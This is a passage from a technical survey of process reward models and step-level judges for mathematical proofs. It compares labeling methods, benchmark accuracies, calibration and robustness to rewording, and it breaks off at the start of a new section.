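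Suppose a PRM gives each step either a high or a low score. It scores 90% of correct steps high and 70% of wrong steps low, so its AUROC is 80%. If its mistakes are independent, it passes every step of a correct eight-step solution only 43% of the time. When the first error is at step 5, it passes the first four steps and rejects the fifth 46% of the time. Its balanced F1 on such solutions would be about 44%.

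The gains in best-of-7 selection were much smaller. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 64.8% to 66.2% with Qwen and from 53.0% to 54.7% with Llama. On two logic benchmarks, it rose by about two points with each model.

Kamoi and colleagues also compared their PRMs with ones trained on other kinds of labels, using best-of-7 on tasks outside mathematics:

| Base model and labels | Language inference | General knowledge, no mathematics | Three BIG-Bench Hard tasks |
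|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no PRM training | 58.4% | 58.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen, human (PRM800K) | 56.4% | 62.0% | 67.1% |
| Qwen, rollouts and judge | 56.8% | 60.4% | 69.3% |
| Qwen, FoVer | 58.4% | 60.4% | 70.7% |
| Llama, no PRM training | 47.8% | 56.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama, rollouts (DeepSeek solutions) | 50.8% | 57.6% | 77.2% |
| Llama, rollouts (Mistral solutions) | 52.2% | 56.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama, FoVer | 55.6% | 54.8% | 80.0% |

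FoVer did well with Llama, except on general knowledge, where it scored below the untrained model, and it made little difference with Qwen. The Qwen comparison is uneven because the PRMs trained on human and judge-checked labels started from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics. None of these tasks tests mathematical steps, and Kamoi and colleagues didn't compare the PRMs on ProcessBench, so we can't tell from the table whether formal labels produce a better judge of mathematics.

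### What can be bounded

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, derive an upper limit on the error of a PRM trained on formally checked steps and used on other steps:

test error ≤ training error + Δ + D + 2DL + sampling terms

Δ is the share of labels that the checker gets wrong. D is the total variation distance between the distributions of training and test steps, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of steps under the two. L limits how sharply the PRM's score can change between similar steps. The sampling terms shrink as the training set grows.

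The theorem assumes that the loss on each step lies between 0 and 1, that the training steps are independent draws, and that the checker's labels change smoothly with a numerical representation of the step. The smoothness assumption is questionable, since changing one digit can make a correct step wrong. The proof also needs the same standard of correctness to apply to formal and written steps, because D doesn't depend on the labels. This requirement can fail too, as when one FoVer PRM gave only 0.68 to a step that rounded 5.444… to 5.44. The rounding was harmless in that solution, and the untrained model scored the step at 1.00.

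If the training error is 5%, the checker is never wrong, D is 0.1 and L is 1, the limit is 35% before the sampling terms. But FoVer's training steps are in formal notation and ProcessBench's steps are mostly in English. The set of all steps in formal notation contains every training step and hardly any test steps, so D is close to 1. The limit then exceeds 100%, which guarantees nothing. *VeriBound* considers values of D only up to 0.30 in its tables. Its experimental figures are also hard to reconcile, with an average accuracy of 78.6% on ProcessBench in one table and an empirical error of 7.8% in another.

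The bound is informative when the new steps closely resemble the formal training steps, but in that case one could run the checker instead. FoVer's success on written solutions is an experimental finding that this theory doesn't explain.

### Errors of translation

Another approach is to translate written steps into a formal language and check the translation. The checker works only on the formal version, so a mistranslation can produce a wrong label even if the checker makes no mistake.

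One of FoVer's examples has this problem. Qwen 2.5 7B translated a word problem in which Simon is 57 in 2022, so he was 45 in 2010. The formal version instead sets his age in 2010 to his current age plus (2010 − 2022 + 2005), which makes him over 2,000 years old. Isabelle accepted a step that copied this expression and rejected the next step, which replaced the part in brackets with 83. Both labels are correct for the formal problem, but neither is much use for judging the solution to the original problem.

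In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) describe a system that translates each step of a proof into Lean and tries to prove it. They tested it on proofs by students on a linear algebra course. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%).

In 12 cases the translator had repaired the student's mistake. A student might leave out a transpose, so that the dimensions of two matrices didn't match. Lean can't compile such a statement, so the translator revised it until it compiled, which removed the error. If all 12 repaired steps passed, about 10% of the incorrect steps would be labelled "correct". A PRM trained on these labels could learn to accept this kind of slip.

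When the translation was faithful, the system rejected 40 of 1,020 correct steps (4%) and accepted one incorrect step, which it had misclassified as a known fact and therefore not checked. The system had a library of lemmas prepared for each course problem, and it would probably reject more correct steps on unfamiliar problems.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested translation into Lean on 227 statements from university textbooks. They counted a translation as acceptable if it compiled and two language models both graded it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could revise its work using Lean's error messages, produced compiling translations for 87.2% of the statements but acceptable ones for only 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of the 198 compiling translations (27%) stated something different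 from the original.

Newer models do far better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translated each statement in a single attempt, and GPT-5.2, one of the two graders, accepted 83% of each model's translations. It accepted only 21% of its own translations, made without tools. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the newer models' 54 rejections and attributed only 4 to translation errors. This suggests that most were grading mistakes, although Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work. Translation may soon stop being the main obstacle for textbook statements. But nearly all textbook statements are true, and a step labeller also has to translate false statements without correcting them, which is where *LeanSide* had the most trouble.

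A common check is to translate the formal version back into prose and compare it with the original, but *FormalRx* (2026) warns that the back-translation can hide errors or introduce new ones. In *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2024), experts approved 87.5% of the translations from Lean into prose for basic theorems and 57.5% for a more general sample. Evidence outside mathematics is thinner. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) reports that human judgements agreed with its automatic check on traffic and wildlife rules, but there were only 25 judgements, all made by one of the paper's authors.

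### Running code and calling tools

Code can check some steps without a formal proof. One line can refute the claim that 481 is prime, which misled a PRM trained on rollout labels. But a program that runs without error may still calculate the wrong thing. *SCI-PRM* (2026), which labels steps in scientific reasoning, runs the code in a solution and then uses rollouts and a language model judge to decide the label.

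Other systems use tools when scoring a solution. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), a language model checking a solution can run Python up to three times, but it still chooses the calculations and interprets the results. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) adds a symbolic verifier to a trained PRM. The verifier raised balanced F1 on two ProcessBench subsets, from 62.1% to 69.8% on OlympiadBench and from 60.2% to 68.5% on Omni-MATH. A checker can therefore improve on a trained PRM's verdicts, though every solution then needs the extra check.

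### Lean labels for written proofs

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) have a language model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, write each step in prose and in Lean at the same time, so they don't need to translate finished proofs. The model gets no feedback from Lean, so its mistakes stay in the proofs. If the Lean proof compiles and a second model call confirms that the prose matches it, every step is labelled "correct". If the proof doesn't compile, the second call decides whether the failure is mathematical or merely formal. For mathematical failures, the failing step and all later ones are labelled "incorrect".

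This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on these proofs and another on PRM800K's human labels, using the same method and number of updates. Both models write out their reasoning before giving verdicts.

| Benchmark and measure | Untrained | Human labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench, every step right | 48.2% | 60.3% | 74.7% |
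| Hard2Verify, balanced accuracy on whole proofs | 37.1% | 63.1% | 72.8% |
| ProcessBench, balanced F1 | 74.3% | 83.0% | 74.9% |
| PRMBench, first error | 42.5% | 43.3% | 47.4% |
| IMO-GradingBench, balanced accuracy on whole proofs | 53.8% | 57.0% | 66.4% |

Training on Lean labels gave the best results on four of the five benchmarks. LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same process as the training data, so the results on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-graded olympiad proofs, are better evidence. However, when choosing among 16 olympiad proofs, the model trained on Lean labels chose a correct one only 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

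The labels are also less certain than the use of Lean suggests. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review a sample without seeing the labels. It disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed the failures classed as formal, but in each of the two largest remaining classes of error, the reviewer still judged 13 of 30 rejected steps to be sound. The researchers attribute most of these to correct steps whose Lean version failed for formal reasons and which the second model misclassified. The "incorrect" labels depend partly on a language model's opinion, and one mistake mislabels every later step in the proof.

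Some labels, like human ones, follow from a convention. One nineteen-step proof stops before reaching its conclusion, so its last step is labelled incorrect, even though that step only defines S as the sum of some numbers, which can't be false.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think that different labelling conventions explain most of the drop on ProcessBench, because Lean rejects true but unjustified steps that ProcessBench's annotators might accept. In a longer training run, the number of times the model flagged a step before the one the annotators had marked rose from 158 at an early checkpoint to 236 and then 379. But the training data changed between the first two checkpoints, and nobody has checked whether the model was wrong to flag those steps. The researchers also didn't train a model on the same proofs with labels from a language model judge, so some of the gains on other benchmarks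 may come from training on proofs rather than from Lean's labels.

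## Accuracy against human step checks

Some of the highest PRM scores on ProcessBench in 2026 come from models that check the reasoning in writing before giving a verdict. The copy of Qwen3-4B that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained on human labels reached a balanced F1 of 83.0%. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) reported 75.8% in November for a 14-billion-parameter generative PRM.

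Each cell below gives the share of flawed solutions in which the model found the first error, then the share of error-free solutions it accepted, because balanced F1 doesn't show whether a model misses errors or raises false alarms.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPRM-14B (2026) | 62.3% / 93.4% | 72.2% / 88.0% | 70.8% / 77.4% | 72.5% / 78.3% | 75.8% |
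| Qwen3-8B, prompted (2026 test) | 58.5% / 94.3% | 66.8% / 85.0% | 58.4% / 77.9% | 58.6% / 75.5% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (2025) | 78.7% / 97.9% | 74.2% / 88.2% | 67.9% / 82.0% | 64.8% / 78.8% | 78.3% |
| o1-mini, prompted (2024) | 88.9% / 97.9% | 83.5% / 95.1% | 80.2% / 95.6% | 74.8% / 91.7% | 87.9% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B (2024) | 61.8% / 82.9% | 43.8% / 62.2% | 17.9% / 31.9% | 14.0% / 41.9% | 42.1% |
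| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B (2023) | 32.4% / 91.7% | 18.0% / 82.0% | 15.0% / 71.1% | 14.2% / 73.0% | 31.5% |

When GPRM judges a step, its input includes the later steps and its own judgments of earlier ones. Without the later steps, it identified the right step in 49.2% of cases and a wrong one in 37.6%. With them, it identified a wrong step in only 15.7%, largely because later steps can show that an odd-looking detour was useful. This method suits finished solutions, but in guided search the policy model would have to complete every candidate before GPRM could score the candidate's next step.

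Zhang, Jiao and colleagues claim that GPRM beats strong baselines by 5.4 points, but that is its lead over R-PRM. In their own table, GenPRM-7B is only 1.5 points behind. The table also omits Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scored higher than GPRM almost two years earlier. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM the strongest overall among the models it compared. Much of the recent progress seems to come from better base models. Qwen3-4B already scored 74.3% in Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' tests before they trained it as a PRM.

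Most open PRMs from 2023 and 2024 scored between 26% and 42%, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that these models typically failed to generalise beyond GSM8K and MATH. They could be too strict as well as too lenient. On OlympiadBench, Skywork-PRM-7B rejected over two thirds of the correct solutions and still found few of the errors.

The prompted model o1-mini did better than all of these PRMs. On Omni-MATH it found 74.8% of the first errors and passed 91.7% of the sound solutions, while the average human annotator matched the panel's label on about 83% of the flawed solutions and 94% of the sound ones. GPRM-14B found nearly as many errors as o1-mini but rejected over a fifth of the sound solutions. I found no balanced F1 scores for the frontier models of 2026 on either ProcessBench or Hard2Verify, but those models would probably come closer to the panel's labels.

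### Olympiad proofs

PRMs and judges do much worse on Hard2Verify, where the solutions are olympiad proofs by stronger models. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested FARE-20B, a judge fine-tuned on 2.5 million examples. It scored 41.5% on the first-error task, and 51.1% after the researchers adjusted its internal activations to change how strict it was. The other scores below come from Pandit and colleagues, who tested 29 models in 2025.

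| Model | First error found in flawed proofs | Sound proofs passed | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-20B, adjusted (2026) | 37.3% | 81.0% | 51.1% |
| FARE-20B (2026) | 28.5% | 76.2% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5 | 62.7% | 78.6% | 69.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 49.4% | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 28.0% | 55.6% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 92.9% | 21.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 1.3% | 97.6% | 2.5% |

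Qwen's 72B PRM scored 78.3% on ProcessBench but 37.3% on Hard2Verify. The Hard2Verify score is imprecise because the PRM appears to have been tested on only 18 sound and 82 flawed proofs, the counts that fit its percentages. The other half of the benchmark was presumably used to tune its threshold. On those counts, the PRM passed 10 of the 18 sound proofs, which is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

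Pandit and colleagues attribute the low scores to lenient judges. Weaker judges tend to score closer to 100% on correct steps and closer to zero on incorrect ones. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98.4% of the correct steps and 89.9% of the incorrect ones. The judges' ranking roughly follows how well they solve such problems themselves, so a model may need some ability to solve a problem to check a solution to it.

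That explanation fits the prompted judges better than the PRM. Qwen's 72B PRM accepted 78% of the incorrect steps, though many of these may only have built on an earlier mistake. It flagged at least one step in 78% of the flawed proofs, so in half of them it flagged a step in the wrong place. It also flagged a step in 44% of the sound proofs. The PRM's difficulty in telling correct steps from incorrect ones is as much a problem on these proofs as its leniency.

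A model's score also depends on how the question is asked. GPT-5 scored 69.7% when asked for the first wrong step, and 75.7% when asked to judge every step, with the first step it marked "incorrect" taken as its answer. With the same change, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5% to 62.8%, but the weaker Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2% to 33.6%.

### Where leniency comes from in a judge

Zhou and colleagues looked at how Qwen3-8B fails as a judge on ProcessBench. In one solution, the policy model simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the answer is x + 59. The judge repeated the wrong result and approved it without recalculating. In another case, it rejected a correct area calculation over the wording of the rectangle's dimensions. The judge's written checks seemed to justify verdicts it had already reached.

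To test this, the researchers collected cases where the judge caught an error on some attempts and missed it on others. They recorded the judge's internal activations at the paragraph break just before it discussed the faulty step. They averaged the activations from the attempts that caught the error, subtracted the average for the attempts that missed it, and added the difference to the judge's activations as it checked new solutions. With this change, the judge accepted up to a third fewer flawed solutions on the MATH part of ProcessBench. A similar adjustment towards leniency cut false rejections by up to 56.5%.

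Each adjustment raised one kind of accuracy and lowered the other when it was applied to every solution. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to predict whether a solution was sound, and used its prediction to choose the direction of the adjustment. This raised Qwen3-8B's average on ProcessBench from 69.9% to 72.3%. The result suggests that a judge's verdict is partly determined before the written check begins, so a persuasive explanation is weak evidence that the judge did the checking it describes.

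### Newer judges on proofs

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini rewrite proofs from Hard2Verify as separate modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language, and then check each module. In one olympiad solution, an early result established only that a set S can't contain both d and −d, but a later lemma used it as if it showed that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. Putting the lemma in its own module, next to the result it cited, exposed the gap.

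Over eight runs, the modular method and direct judging each found about 90% of the incorrect steps. GPT-5 had found 78.7% in a single run. However, the researchers counted a step as incorrect if any of the eight runs flagged it, so false alarms accumulated too. If each run independently flagged 3% of correct steps, eight runs would together flag 22% of them. The modular method raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof than direct judging.

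Errors in research papers are harder to find. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers containing an error that their authors later corrected. GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of these errors even after eight runs. The researchers also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems. Expert referees had found 24 errors in these proofs. A single run of the modular method found 66% of these errors, compared with 54% for direct judging. The share of objections that matched a referee's was similar, at 77% for the modular method and 76% for direct judging.

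The difference between 66% and 54% is about three errors. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports and decided which objections matched, so people didn't check every part of the scoring. These percentages are recall and precision, so they can't be compared with balanced F1.

### False positives on PRMBench

On PRMBench, a test built by planting errors in solutions from the PRM800K dataset, people scored 83.8 out of 100. GPRM-14B scored 74.6, the highest model score in Zhang, Jiao and colleagues' comparison. The test may have suited GPRM-14B unusually well, because its training data also included planted errors and hard examples from PRM800K.

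The overall score combines performance on correct and incorrect steps, so it can hide a large difference between the two. Agrawal and colleagues report the two rates separately, and the balanced F1 in the last column is derived from them.

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected | PRMBench score | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 65.5 | 46.4% |
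| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 60.0 | 34.7% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 64.3 | 63.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 50.5 | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.9% | 58.2% | 66.8 | 68.4% |

Qwen's 7B PRM accepts 69.3% of incorrect steps (its false-positive rate). It still ranks slightly above ThinkPRM-7B on PRMBench's own score, although ThinkPRM-7B catches far more incorrect steps. For a developer who wants to keep bad steps out of training data, the share of incorrect steps a PRM rejects is a better first check than its PRMBench score.

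Some of these false positives are redundant or circular steps rather than mathematical mistakes. In Zhang, Jiao and colleagues' breakdown, the Qwen PRM scored 49.0 on redundant steps and 55.1 on circular ones, but 71.0 on the group of categories that tests whether steps are sound. That fits with its better results on ProcessBench, which doesn't list redundancy as an error.

Generative PRMs are also harder to score consistently. Agrawal and colleagues list GenPRM-7B at 50.5 on PRMBench, while Zhang, Jiao and colleagues list it at 67.4. This 17-point difference is much larger than the gaps between most competing PRMs, and probably reflects how each team prompted the model and read its verdicts.

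### Why best-of-N overstates a PRM's skill

Because best-of-N checks only final answers, it can rank PRMs in the wrong order. Suppose PRM A selects solutions with right answers to 50 of 100 hard problems, but half of those solutions contain an error. PRM B selects solutions with right answers to 45, and a third of those contain an error. A scores higher on best-of-N, although B selected 30 error-free solutions and A only 25.

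Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. The table shows how often each PRM found the first error. The last column pools all 521 cases, including seven from GSM8K.

| PRM | MATH (94 cases) | OlympiadBench (161) | Omni-MATH (259) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 76.6% | 62.7% | 64.5% | 66% |
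| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68.1% | 48.4% | 56.0% | 56% |
| Qwen 7B, human labels | 50.0% | 31.7% | 28.2% | 33% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 27.7% | 18.0% | 20.8% | 21% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 26.6% | 14.3% | 13.1% | 17% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 12.8% | 13.7% | 14.7% | 14% |
| Qwen 7B, Math-Shepherd's rollout labels | 9.6% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 4% |

The PRM in the last row had a best-of-8 accuracy of 64.3%, only 0.6 points below the PRM trained on human labels, even though the human-label PRM found these errors about nine times as often. Best-of-8 accuracy barely reflects how well a PRM finds such errors. Finding them can even lower the score, since a PRM that correctly marks down a flawed solution may pass over a correct final answer.

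A right final answer makes errors harder to find for only some PRMs. Qwen's 72B PRM found the first error in 64.8% of all flawed Omni-MATH solutions and in 64.5% of those with right answers. The PRM trained on human labels shows a similarly small difference. But the one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels found the first error in 18.9% of all flawed MATH solutions and only 9.6% of those with right answers. On Omni-MATH, its rates were 4.0% and 1.2%. Its step scores apparently depend heavily on whether the solution is likely to reach the right answer.

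### Drift towards outcome judging

Zhang and colleagues also recorded which step received the lowest score when PRMs rated Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's solutions. The final step scored lowest in over 40% of solutions rated by Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and both EurusPRM models. Solutions in ProcessBench average five to nine steps, so if every step were equally likely to score lowest, the final step would do so in roughly 11% to 20% of solutions. The share was much lower for the Qwen team's own PRMs.

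A solution's lowest step score matters most under the minimum rule, and usually under the product rule. If that score falls on the step that states the answer, the PRM is largely selecting solutions by their answers, as an ORM would. Zhang and colleagues attribute this focus on answers to developers optimising their PRMs for best-of-N.

For some of these models, the training labels are a simpler explanation. At the final step, a rollout has nothing left to complete, so its label records only whether the answer is right. Math-Shepherd's PRM learned from such labels, and the EurusPRM models derive their step scores from outcome labels. They would lean towards judging outcomes even without best-of-N tuning.

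An ORM can judge steps about as well as a weak PRM. When Zhang and colleagues had their 72-billion-parameter ORM score each solution one step at a time, it averaged 38.9% on ProcessBench, above most of the early PRMs. On OlympiadBench, it found 28.1% of the first errors and accepted 56.6% of the sound solutions.

### Judges that reason, and what they cost

A prompted judge needs no step labels, but it can fail to give a verdict. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *Process Reward Models That Think* that open reasoning models often looped, ran out of space or tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution. Small changes to the instructions also changed their scores. When one 14-billion-parameter model reached the right verdict, its checks were mostly under 3,000 tokens long, while many of its wrong checks ran to 7,000 or 8,000.

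The researchers fixed this with a small amount of training. They had QwQ-32B-Preview write checks of PRM800K solutions and kept 1,000 that were well formed, not too long and in agreement with the human label on every step. These checks cover about 8,000 labels. Fine-tuning on them produced ThinkPRM, whose checks are usually 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Training the largest version took about four and a half hours on one GPU.

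ThinkPRM scored up to 8 F1 points higher on ProcessBench than a discriminative PRM built on the same base model and trained on all 712,000 labels. It also beat the untrained judge, although some of that gain came from producing valid verdicts. The smallest version improved by over 70 points on the two olympiad sets.

ThinkPRM used about 1% of the PRM800K labels, which Khalifa and colleagues present as a saving. But it also learned from written checks generated by QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 71.5% on ProcessBench without any PRM training. The discriminative PRM had no such teacher and had to score each solution in a single pass, while ThinkPRM could generate thousands of tokens to check one.

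The usual estimate of a model's computation is 2MT operations, where M is the number of parameters it uses per token and T is the number of tokens it processes. A discriminative 7-billion-parameter PRM needs about 14 trillion operations to read a 1,000-token solution. The 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM needs 28 to 140 trillion just to write its check. ThinkPRM is also slower per operation, because a model reads many tokens at once but writes them one at a time.

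More computation helps a judge most when it goes into longer reasoning. Pandit and colleagues found that raising gpt-oss-20B's reasoning effort from low to high lifted its balanced F1 on Hard2Verify's individual steps from 59.7% to 70.9%, while majority votes over up to 16 low-effort checks made no meaningful difference. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, eight votes took nearly eight times the computation but raised the share of first errors that Qwen3-8B found only from 18.0% to 18.8%. Voting had helped Rahman and colleagues' judge label ordinary problems, but on olympiad proofs the judges seem to miss the same errors every time, so voting adds little.

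Model size is also a poor guide to how well a judge performs for the compute it uses. FARE-20B, which uses only part of its network for each token, reached 51.1% with Zhou and colleagues' adjustment, using about 10 trillion operations per proof. Qwen3-14B used 111 trillion and reached 30.4%.

Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge the steps in their own proofs, and each model's share of correct judgements was higher than its share of correct steps. This suggests that checking is easier than solving, which is hopeful for cheaper judges. But the comparison sets a low bar. A judge that called every step correct would have an accuracy equal to the share of correct steps, so it would match the solver without checking anything.

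### Calibration

A PRM is calibrated if its scores match how often the steps are correct. For example, 80% of steps scored 0.8 should be correct. A PRM can rank steps well and still be poorly calibrated, which matters when developers multiply its scores or reject steps below a threshold.

Benchmark builders mostly tune the PRMs' thresholds, as on Hard2Verify. *LSR-Ben*, a benchmark of science and logic, used 40 labelled solutions to choose a separate threshold for each subject for PRMs with numerical scores. A user with no labelled examples can't do this and may get worse results than the published ones.

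Even with a tuned threshold, the meaning of a pass depends on how many steps are wrong. Qwen's 72B PRM accepted 89.5% of the correct steps on Hard2Verify and 77.9% of the incorrect ones. Across the benchmark, 58% of steps are correct. Among the steps that this PRM accepts, the share is therefore

0.58 × 0.895 / (0.58 × 0.895 + 0.42 × 0.779) ≈ 61%

Learning that the PRM accepted a step raises the chance that it is correct by only three percentage points.

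When few steps are wrong, most of a PRM's rejections can be false alarms. At the PRMBench rates for Qwen's 7B PRM, if 10% of steps were wrong, the model would correctly reject 3.1% of all steps and wrongly reject 4.2%.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) has the PRM estimate how far to trust its own score. Its model, BetaPRM, outputs a mean score μ and a concentration κ, which is higher when the model is more certain. From these it calculates a spread and subtracts part of it:

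σ = √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) )

adjusted score = μ − 0.5σ

For a step with a mean score of 0.8, a concentration of 3 gives a spread of 0.2 and an adjusted score of 0.70. A concentration of 63 gives a spread of 0.05 and an adjusted score of 0.775. The adjustment therefore lowers a step's score more when the PRM's estimate is less certain. It can't help with a wrong step that the PRM scores high with a small spread, and training on labels from a consistently wrong labeller would produce this kind of error.

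### Science, agents and code

*LSR-Ben* tests error detection outside mathematics, with 3,595 solutions from four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. PRMs that detect errors well in mathematics did much worse on it, while general language models remained useful at detecting errors. Nearly all the PRMs had been trained only on mathematics.

The kinds of error help to explain the gap. In biology, 43.5% of the errors were false claims about the subject, which a PRM can't detect by following the argument. In chemistry, 46.5% were calculation errors, which are much closer to the errors in a mathematical PRM's training data. In each of the five logic sets, over 80% were faulty inferences.

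On this benchmark, PRMs tended to overlook errors, while prompted models tended to report too many. On Hard2Verify, the prompted models mostly passed sound proofs but missed errors, and the PRMs rejected many sound proofs. How strict either type of judge is therefore depends on the threshold, the prompt and the difficulty of the problems.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues tested GPRM, without further training, on Agent Error Bench, which covers AI agents that use tools over many steps. The 14-billion-parameter version located the earliest error in 54.0% of runs, compared with 45.0% for a debugging system built on GPT-4.1 and 28.0% for GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt. Some skill evidently carries over from mathematics. But GPT-4.1 is an old baseline, and the scores don't measure how often a judge would fault a sound run.

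Current frontier models do much better on a related task. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested judges on 2,586 criteria for agents' work, 411 about the process and the rest about the outcome. The best judge built on GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the reference verdict on about 97% of the unmet criteria and 98% of the met ones. It cost $298, or about 12 cents per criterion. Another judge built on the same model cost $2,058 and was slightly less accurate. The cheapest judge cost $76 and was right on only 73% of the criteria. Specific criteria are easier to judge than open-ended reasoning steps, so these judges would probably be less accurate at finding the first error in a solution.

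For code, the evidence is indirect. ThinkPRM beat a discriminative PRM by 4.5 points on programming problems from LiveCodeBench and by 8 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. Both results measure how often the final solution was right after the PRM helped choose it, so, like best-of-N results in mathematics, they don't directly show how accurately the PRM judges individual steps.

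## Sensitivity to wording, order and number of steps

A PRM can agree with human labels on a benchmark for the wrong reason. If sound solutions tend to be neatly written, a PRM that rewards neat writing will do well until it meets neatly written nonsense. Researchers test for this by altering a solution and comparing its scores:

ΔR = R(altered solution) − R(original solution)

ΔR should be close to 0 when the change leaves the mathematics intact, and well below 0 when it breaks the logic, provided the original score was high enough to fall. A PRM has to pass both tests, because one that gave every solution 0.8 would pass the first perfectly but fail the second.

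### Rewording and broken logic

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B. They used GPT-4o to alter ProcessBench solutions in eight ways. The first four alterations in the table preserve the mathematics.

| Alteration | Mean ΔR, Qwen | Mean ΔR, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
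| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording and changes in wordiness shifted the vast majority of scores by less than 0.1. The PRMs were much less consistent at detecting broken logic. Changed numbers and added assumptions strongly affected the scores from Qwen's PRM, while the added assumptions often barely affected Skywork's.

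Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. The table is evidence against this for Qwen's PRM. Its score dropped by 0.85 on average when the numbers in the question changed and the solution stayed the same word for word, so the solution's fluency can't explain the drop.

The paper's account of swapped questions is also inconsistent. According to the main text, Skywork's PRM reliably penalises them, with the distribution of score drops peaking at about 0.8, while Qwen's PRM mostly keeps its high scores. But in the appendix table, Qwen's PRM has the larger average drop. Skywork's average change is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more. It is therefore unclear which PRM handles swapped questions better. There is a similar conflict over added assumptions, which Qwen's PRM misses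 according to a figure caption, although the table gives its average drop for them as 0.78. These inconsistencies weaken the claim about fluency, which relies on each PRM having its own blind spots.

People reviewed only the cases where the score moved by more than 0.5, so GPT-4o alone had to catch faulty alterations in the rest. Any it missed could make the PRMs look steadier under rewording, and less sensitive to broken logic, than they are. The researchers also used the lowest step score for Qwen's PRM but the last step's score for Skywork's. A single bad step can lower the minimum, which may explain part of Qwen's larger drops.

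### Removing or swapping the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had earlier measured how such changes affect best-of-N selection by altering the PRM's input and checking whether it still selected solutions with correct answers. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, recalculated from the individual results because two of the printed averages don't match them.

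| What the PRM saw | Qwen 7B policy model, Skywork 7B PRM, best of 16 | Llama 1B policy model, RLHFlow 8B PRM, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 67.4% | 33.0% |
| No question | 67.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of the steps removed | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| Second half of the steps removed | 65.5% | 29.7% |
| Another problem's question | 64.5% | 23.2% |
| No selection by a PRM | 64.4% | 24.8% |

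Removing the question had little effect, but replacing it with another eliminated the benefit of using a PRM. Xu and colleagues infer that reward models score a text on its consistency rather than on whether its reasoning solves the problem.

That is only partly convincing. A written solution usually repeats enough of the problem for a reader to reconstruct it, so a competent judge could also assess the solution without seeing the question. The results with swapped questions show that the PRMs do compare the solution with the question when they are given one. In separate tests, changing the numbers in the question also changed a smaller Skywork PRM's scores more than deleting the question did. These score changes are desirable, because a correct solution to a different problem is a wrong answer to this one.

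*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) reports that PRMs prefer responses with similar underlying patterns. This fits the consistency explanation, but correct solutions to the same problem also tend to resemble each other.

### Restated steps, reordered steps and confident phrasing

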